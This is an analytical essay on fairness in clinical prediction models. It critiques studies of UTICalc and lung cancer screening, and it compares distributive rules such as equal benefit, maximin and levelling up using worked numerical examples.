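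The p-value also doesn't fit the other numbers. The figure after each ± is a standard deviation across repeated random samples of the test data. The change in the utility gap, 0.0083, is about three times its standard deviation of 0.0027, which would normally give a p-value of about 0.002. The change in true positive rates is twice its standard deviation, which would normally give about 0.05, yet the reported value is below 0.0001. By this measure, the evidence is stronger for a change in the utility gap than for a change in true positive rates.

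The discrepancy may have arisen because the test for the utility gap treated the two versions as if they had been tried on different children. That would give a p-value of about 0.39, close to the reported 0.437. But the same method would give about 0.44 for the true positive rates, so it can't explain both results. Each random sample also contained only 100 children instead of 292, which makes the estimates look less certain than they are. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the study can't establish whether the revision changed the utility gap.

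Even a reliable change in the gap would be hard to interpret. The researchers calculated each version's expected utility from its own risk estimates, although they knew from urine cultures which children had an infection. The 2018 version gave Black children lower risk estimates, and therefore higher expected utility. Removing race would narrow the calculated gap even if every child's care stayed the same. Recalibrating the estimates barely changed average utility, but it makes the gap trustworthy only if the recalibrated estimates are correct within each group.

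A higher average for Black children isn't necessarily a sign of unfairness to others either. If fewer Black children have infections, they will do better on average under almost any policy.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of race, because the revision also added two predictors. These may help explain why the catheter recommendation changed for 26% of the children (77 of 292), compared with 2% to 5% of people in the study by Coots and colleagues. Among Black children, 27 gained a recommendation for a catheter and 7 lost one. Among other children, 8 gained one and 35 lost one.

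The revision therefore shifted catheterization, an uncomfortable procedure, from other children towards Black children, while probably finding more of the infections that Black children had. Whether this was an improvement depends on how bad catheterization is compared with a missed infection. The utilities are least informative about this comparison, since they are nearly the same for a healthy child who had a catheter and one who didn't.

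The study is good evidence that the two kinds of fairness measure need not change by similar amounts, which already followed from the algebra, but poor evidence about whether Black children were better off with the 2018 or the 2022 version.

Kinlin and colleagues provide better data on the 2022 version of UTICalc, though they don't report results by race. They followed 2,561 children at two Canadian hospitals, 111 of whom had infections. Doctors decided for themselves which children to test, sometimes using the calculator at one of the hospitals. They tested the urine of 1,157 children and missed two infections. Following UTICalc with a 2% threshold would have meant testing 1,719 children and missing four infections. A 5% threshold would have meant testing 731 and missing 20.

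If testing is worthwhile at a risk of 2%, these counts give a net benefit of about 342 per 10,000 for the doctors' decisions, 289 for the calculator, and 238 for testing everyone. If testing is worthwhile only at 5%, the calculator's net benefit is slightly higher than the doctors', at 224 against 210. The comparison may favor the doctors, because the researchers relied on parents to report infections in untested children, and about a fifth of those parents did not respond. The results still show that it can be misleading to assume, as Anderson and colleagues did, that doctors simply follow a model.

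### How few fairness metrics measure clinical utility

Studies that calculate benefit remain unusual. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies published from 2014 to 2024, selected from 820 records screened across five databases. It found 63 different fairness metrics, only 19 of which were designed for health care.

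| What the metric compares between groups | Metrics | Designed for health care |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone, without outcomes | 15 | 3 |
| How well the model ranks patients by risk | 12 | 5 |
| Calibration | 5 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy of the risk estimates | 5 | 0 |
| Particular error rates or predictive values | 18 | 6 |
| Summaries of all errors | 7 | 3 |
| Clinical utility | 1 | 1 |

The only metric for clinical utility was subgroup net benefit, from Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues. Two other metrics seemed to draw on ideas about utility, but their developers had not presented them as utility metrics or designed them for medicine. Matos and colleagues recommend subgroup net benefit when there is a clear clinical reason to use it, but say it needs more testing. They advise against the widely used equalized odds, partly because it combines two error rates in a way that is hard to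 interpret.

The count of one may be slightly too low. The database search ended in October 2024, before Naderalvojoud and colleagues published their proposal to compare standardised net benefit between groups. The reviewers also left "bias", "parity" and "disparity" out of their search terms because they considered them too ambiguous. Even if the review missed several metrics, though, few of the field's metrics would measure clinical utility. The reviewers counted how many metrics exist, not how often researchers use each one.

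Matos and colleagues also found that researchers rarely report confidence intervals for fairness metrics, even though some groups are very small. If a group has few patients, a hospital that compares net benefit instead of error rates could still easily mistake a chance difference for a real one, or miss a real difference.

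## Whether benefit should be equal

Even if a hospital could measure benefit properly, with good evidence on how well treatment works in each group and how much each kind of error harms patients, it would still have to decide how to distribute that benefit. It could aim for equal benefit, but a policy that achieves this can leave every group with less benefit than another policy would.

### Four rules and three policies

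A hospital is considering three changes to the care of groups E and F, which have 1,000 people each. The invented figures below are subgroup net benefit per 1,000 people, so a group that suffered no harm from the disease or its treatment would score 1,000. Policy 1 expands treatment equally in both groups. Policy 2 introduces a model that works better for group F, whose medical records are more complete. Policy 3 moves staff from clinics that serve group F to clinics that serve group E.

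| | Current care | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group E | 800 | 830 (+30) | 820 (+20) | 850 (+50) |
| Group F | 900 | 930 (+30) | 960 (+60) | 890 (−10) |
| Total gain | | 60 | 80 | 40 |
| Gap between groups | 100 | 100 | 140 | 40 |

Four rules lead to different choices:

- Equal benefit: both groups gain the same amount. Only policy 1 qualifies.
- Greatest total: the hospital adds up the gains and chooses policy 2.
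- Greatest benefit for the worst-off group, also called maximin: the hospital chooses policy 3, which brings group E to 850.
- Some benefit for every group, with no group's harm offset by another's gain: policies 1 and 2 qualify, and policy 3 does not.

The first and third rules also depend on whether the hospital compares levels of health or gains. If equal benefit means equal levels of health, as in the 2019 formula, none of the policies achieves it, though policy 3 comes closest. If the worst-off group is the one that gains least, maximin selects policy 1, under which each group gains at least 30.

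The fourth rule comes from Goodman, Goel and Cullen's editorial, *Machine Learning, Health Disparities, and Causal Reasoning*, which adds it to the basic test that more people should be better off with an intervention than without it. The rule excludes some policies but doesn't rank the rest. A policy that gained 1 for group E and 79 for group F would pass. Because it applies to "all identifiable groups", the rule becomes stricter as the hospital divides patients more finely. If group E contained two ethnic groups and one of them lost out under policy 1, that policy would fail too.

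*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* gives a general framework for such rules. Anyone who defines fairness between groups has to choose how to measure utility, which groups to compare, which differences between people justify unequal results, and what pattern a just distribution should follow. The usual criteria, such as equalized odds and predictive parity, differ in the first three choices, but all use equality as the pattern. The paper describes three alternatives to equality, including maximin.

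Prioritarianism gives extra weight to the worst-off group. The hospital chooses the policy with the highest value of k × EU(worst-off) + EU(better-off), where k is greater than 1. In the table, policy 2 has the highest value if k is below about 2.3, and policy 3 does if k is above that. Policy 1 does not come first at any weight, so a hospital that prefers it needs another reason, such as valuing equal gains or refusing to take anything from group F. Sufficientarianism requires every group to reach a minimum level. A minimum of 825 would permit policies 1 and 3.

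The framework makes these choices explicit but doesn't settle them. In its cancer drug example, the paper adopts maximin on the grounds that caution about risk is reasonable in health care. That is a weak argument for such a demanding rule. Maximin would favour a gain of 1 for group E over a gain of 50 for group F, as long as group E remained worse off.

### The levelling-down objection

Suppose the hospital adopts policy 2 and then deletes useful information from group F's records until that group also gains only 20. The groups now benefit equally, but nobody in group E is better off and group F has lost 40. Philosophers call this levelling down. Critics object to equality as an aim because it seems to make such a change an improvement, even though the change helps no one.

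In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many fairness methods achieve equality in practice by making every group worse off or by bringing better-served groups down to the level of the worst-served. For example, if a cancer screening model misses more cases in one group than in another, developers can equalize its error rates by making it miss more cases in the better-served group. Mittelstadt and colleagues attribute the problem to defining fairness simply as reducing the gaps between groups while preserving as much accuracy as possible. This definition commits developers to strict egalitarianism, which few of them have argued for.

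The random 5% referral policy in the diabetes study is a numerical example. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues called it "purely fair", and it satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, because everyone has the same chance of selection whatever their group or future health. According to the paper's formula, with the same threshold and treatment effect as before, it would cost Asian participants about 30 per 10,000 and white participants about 44. The gap between them would therefore narrow by about 14, entirely because white participants lost more. (The paper reports a narrowing of 25, which is what the formula gives if treatment is fully effective.)

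In the cancer drug example, both groups can lose when a hospital equalizes treatment rates. The hospital treats minority patients whom the drug harms on average, and it may also have to refuse the drug to majority patients who would benefit. A majority patient with a 60% chance of avoiding side effects would expect to lose 0.32 years of healthy life with the drug but loses 0.4 without it, so refusing treatment increases the expected loss by 0.08 years.

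Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose "levelling up", which requires a model to reach a minimum rate of performance for every group. This sufficientarian rule gives no reason to make the model worse for the group it serves best. But setting a minimum for a measure such as sensitivity can also do harm. In the earlier example, raising group D's sensitivity to match group C's left group D worse off than if nobody in it were treated. A minimum level of net benefit would prevent this, although the hospital might need better data or a better treatment to reach it.

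### Replies from egalitarians

Most egalitarians don't want to level down. A pluralist egalitarian values equality alongside other things, including how well people's lives go, and so can say that deleting group F's data makes the distribution better in one respect but much worse overall. This reply is consistent, and it fits the 2019 paper by Pfohl and colleagues, who wanted to equalize utility as well as maximize its total. It doesn't settle how much total benefit a hospital should give up for a given gain in equality.

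Another reply is that equality matters because of what inequality does to people. In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, O'Neill (2008) draws on the philosophers John Rawls, T. M. Scanlon and Thomas Nagel to list several of these effects. Inequality can stigmatize people with lower status, give some people power over others, weaken self-respect, encourage servility, and damage relations across a society. O'Neill finds it hard to see why an unequal distribution would be bad apart from such effects.

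On this view, reducing an advantage can help the people without it, even if they receive no more treatment. If one ethnic group had to use a visibly worse clinic, its patients might feel that the health system treated them as inferior. Closing the better clinic to everyone could conceivably reduce that harm, though improving the worse one would be far better. The argument is much weaker when few patients know about the inequality. Women and men are unlikely to regard each other differently because one sex gains slightly more from a statin calculator, so making the calculator worse for that sex would have no such benefit.

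O'Neill also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between telic and deontic egalitarians. Telic egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others, whatever the cause. Deontic egalitarians object to inequality only when it results from wrongdoing, so they can easily reject levelling down. If group E gains less under policy 2 because researchers neglected to collect its data, the neglect is the injustice, and spoiling group F's data would not correct it.

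Equality can also be limited to policies that harm no one. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* suggests combining equal expected utility with a safeguard that no group ends up worse off than it would be without any fairness requirement. Whether a policy meets such a safeguard depends on the baseline. Compared with current care, policy 1 harms neither group. But if the hospital would have chosen policy 2 without a fairness requirement, policy 1 leaves group F 30 worse off, and the safeguard rules it out. A hospital that uses this stricter baseline can rarely move towards equality unless it finds a new policy that is better for the worse-off group.

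### Unequal gains that close old gaps

Equal gains also leave existing inequalities in place, so some egalitarians would reject them. Policy 1 raises both groups by 30 and preserves the gap of 100, but the diabetes policy narrowed the gap because Asian participants gained much more than white participants. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues consider this result fairer than the unequal gains alone might suggest, and they recommend raising subgroup net benefit where it is lowest.

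The case for unequal gains is strongest when the existing gap is unjust. If group E has more disease because of poverty or discrimination, telic and deontic egalitarians can agree that it should gain more. They may disagree when the gap has no unjust cause. For example, men have more heart attacks than women at most ages, but a deontic egalitarian need not want a statin policy to favour men until the sexes are equally healthy. A prioritarian would still give some extra weight to gains for whichever sex was worse off.

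One group can gain more than another without anyone being harmed. Suppose the hospital found money for new staff in group E's clinics and left group F's clinics alone, so that E reached 850 and F stayed at 900. This seems clearly better than current care, but it would fail a strict reading of the fourth rule because group F gains nothing. Requiring each group to benefit makes more sense for a model used on everyone than for a programme designed to help a disadvantaged group, where it is enough that nobody else is harmed.

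### When groups do not compete

If treatment is plentiful, the rules conflict less than the table suggests. The hospital can then choose the best policy for each group, which maximizes both the total benefit and the benefit to the worst-off group. Every group also does at least as well as under current care, provided that current care remains an option. Of the four rules, only equal benefit could require a different choice.

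The best policies gave net benefits of 0.056 for group C and 0.011 for group D. With the same predictions and treatment, the only way to equalize them is to reduce group C's benefit to 0.011 or less. Equal benefit therefore conflicts with the other rules exactly when it requires levelling down.

Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, go further and argue that fairness is not really at issue in such decisions. They call a prediction non-polar when neither a high nor a low estimate is always better for the patient. Someone deciding whether to take a statin, for example, just wants an accurate estimate, and so does the doctor. A prediction is polar when one end of the scale is better for the person concerned. Patients on a waiting list want a high priority score, and parents being screened for child abuse want a low risk score. Paulus and Kent draw on the idea that questions of justice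 arise when people make conflicting claims, which happens with polar predictions but not with the statin decision.

They still think that poor calibration or biased labels can give some groups worse advice, but that the remedy is a more accurate model, which can include race if race improves the predictions. They consider an unbiased model sufficient in this setting, even if some groups gain more from it than others.

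This argument is convincing against worsening one group's statin advice to match another's, but it is a weaker reason to stop asking about fairness, because groups may have competed for resources before the patient saw a doctor. Researchers with a fixed budget can recruit more people from one group or another, and developers can spend their time improving predictions for either. Groups can also compete when a hospital uses one cut-off for everyone. If the model overestimates men's risk and underestimates women's, raising the cut-off might help men and harm women. Separate models or cut-offs would remove that conflict, if the hospital is able and permitted to use them.

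The same prediction can also serve different purposes. Paulus and Kent mention equations that estimate kidney function, which doctors use to choose drug doses and to decide who can join a transplant list. When a doctor is setting a dose, the patient wants only an accurate estimate. When the estimate is used for the transplant list, a patient who appears sicker may get an organ that another patient also needs.

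### When one group's treatment displaces another's

The lung cancer screening study by Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues compares the same programme with and without a limit on scans. The models predicted who would develop lung cancer within six years. The researchers took the 1.5% threshold from British and American screening programmes and set λ at 0.20, an estimate of how much screening reduces deaths from lung cancer. They divided participants into fifths by deprivation, using the Townsend score, a British measure, and compared the groups.

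Without screening, subgroup net benefit was 9,975 per 10,000 in the least deprived fifth and 9,933 in the most deprived. With enough scans for everyone above the threshold, the model that included deprivation added 5.0 per 10,000 in the most deprived fifth (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 5.8), 2.1 in the next most deprived, and less in the others. The gap between the most and least deprived fifths shrank from 42 to 38. This policy benefited every fifth, and the most deprived fifth the most, so it fails equal benefit but satisfies the other rules fairly well.

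The researchers then supposed that scans were available for only 3% or 1% of people, and varied the threshold between 1.5% and 10%, separately for the most deprived fifth and for everyone else. They looked for the Pareto frontier, which is the set of policies where increasing either the overall benefit or the benefit to the most deprived fifth would reduce the other. The frontier runs from the policy with the greatest overall benefit to the one with the greatest benefit to the most deprived fifth.

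With scans for 3% of people, overall benefit varied by 0.8 per 10,000 along the frontier, and benefit for the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2 per 10,000. With scans for 1%, the ranges were 0.7 and 2.8.

Comparing these ranges makes the loss to other patients from favouring deprived patients look smaller than it is, because the overall figure is an average over five times as many people. Suppose each fifth contains 10,000 people. Under the 3% limit, moving from one end of the frontier to the other gains 4.2 for the most deprived fifth but lowers the total for all 50,000 people by 4.0, so the other four fifths lose 8.2 between them, about twice what the most deprived gain. Under the 1% limit, they lose 6.3 while the most deprived gain 2.8. Choosing the end that favours the most deprived therefore means counting a gain to them as worth at least about twice the same gain to others.

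If the model is well calibrated, the policy with the greatest total benefit uses the same risk threshold for everyone, so the last person scanned in a deprived area has the same risk as the last person scanned elsewhere. Shifting a few scans to deprived patients from that point reduces total benefit very little. The loss grows as the thresholds move further apart, because the hospital has to pass over people at increasingly high risk to scan people at lower risk. A modest preference for deprived patients is therefore easier to justify than the policy that does the most for them.

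The size of the ranges is also doubtful. A variation of 4.2 is nearly all of the 5.0 that the most deprived fifth gained with unlimited scans. Yet scanning only the 3% of people at highest risk should still benefit that fifth considerably, because lung cancer is most common there. The researchers may have calculated the frontier as if treatment were fully effective, which would also explain their figure for random diabetes referrals. If so, the ranges under the 3% limit should be about 0.16 and 0.84 in the units used for the programme's gains, and the exchange rate would still be about two to one.

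Paulus and Kent describe two ways to deal with unfairness when patients compete for treatment. In an input-focused approach, modelers leave out race and possible proxies for it, and keep only well-established causes of the outcome. In an output-focused approach, modelers examine who gets treatment and adjust the result, for instance by using different thresholds for different groups, as with the lower threshold for deprived patients.

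These approaches can conflict. Paulus and Kent suggest that using race to ration care would generally be unethical even if it made the allocation more efficient, as it would be for a bank deciding on loans. But when Coots and colleagues simulated rationed statins, adding race to the model increased the benefit to Black patients. A hospital that left race out to treat everyone alike could therefore do less for a group at higher risk. Maximin supports including race in that case, while a principle against allocating treatment by race forbids it, and measuring benefit cannot settle which should prevail. Paulus and Kent want patients, clinicians, insurers and legal and ethical experts to help decide how large a disparity is tolerable.

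Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues point out that a health system can also provide more treatment. In their study, providing enough scans for just under 5% of people instead of 3% would remove the conflict between deprived patients and everyone else. However, if the money for the extra scans came from another service, that service's patients would lose some benefit, and the frontier does not include that loss.
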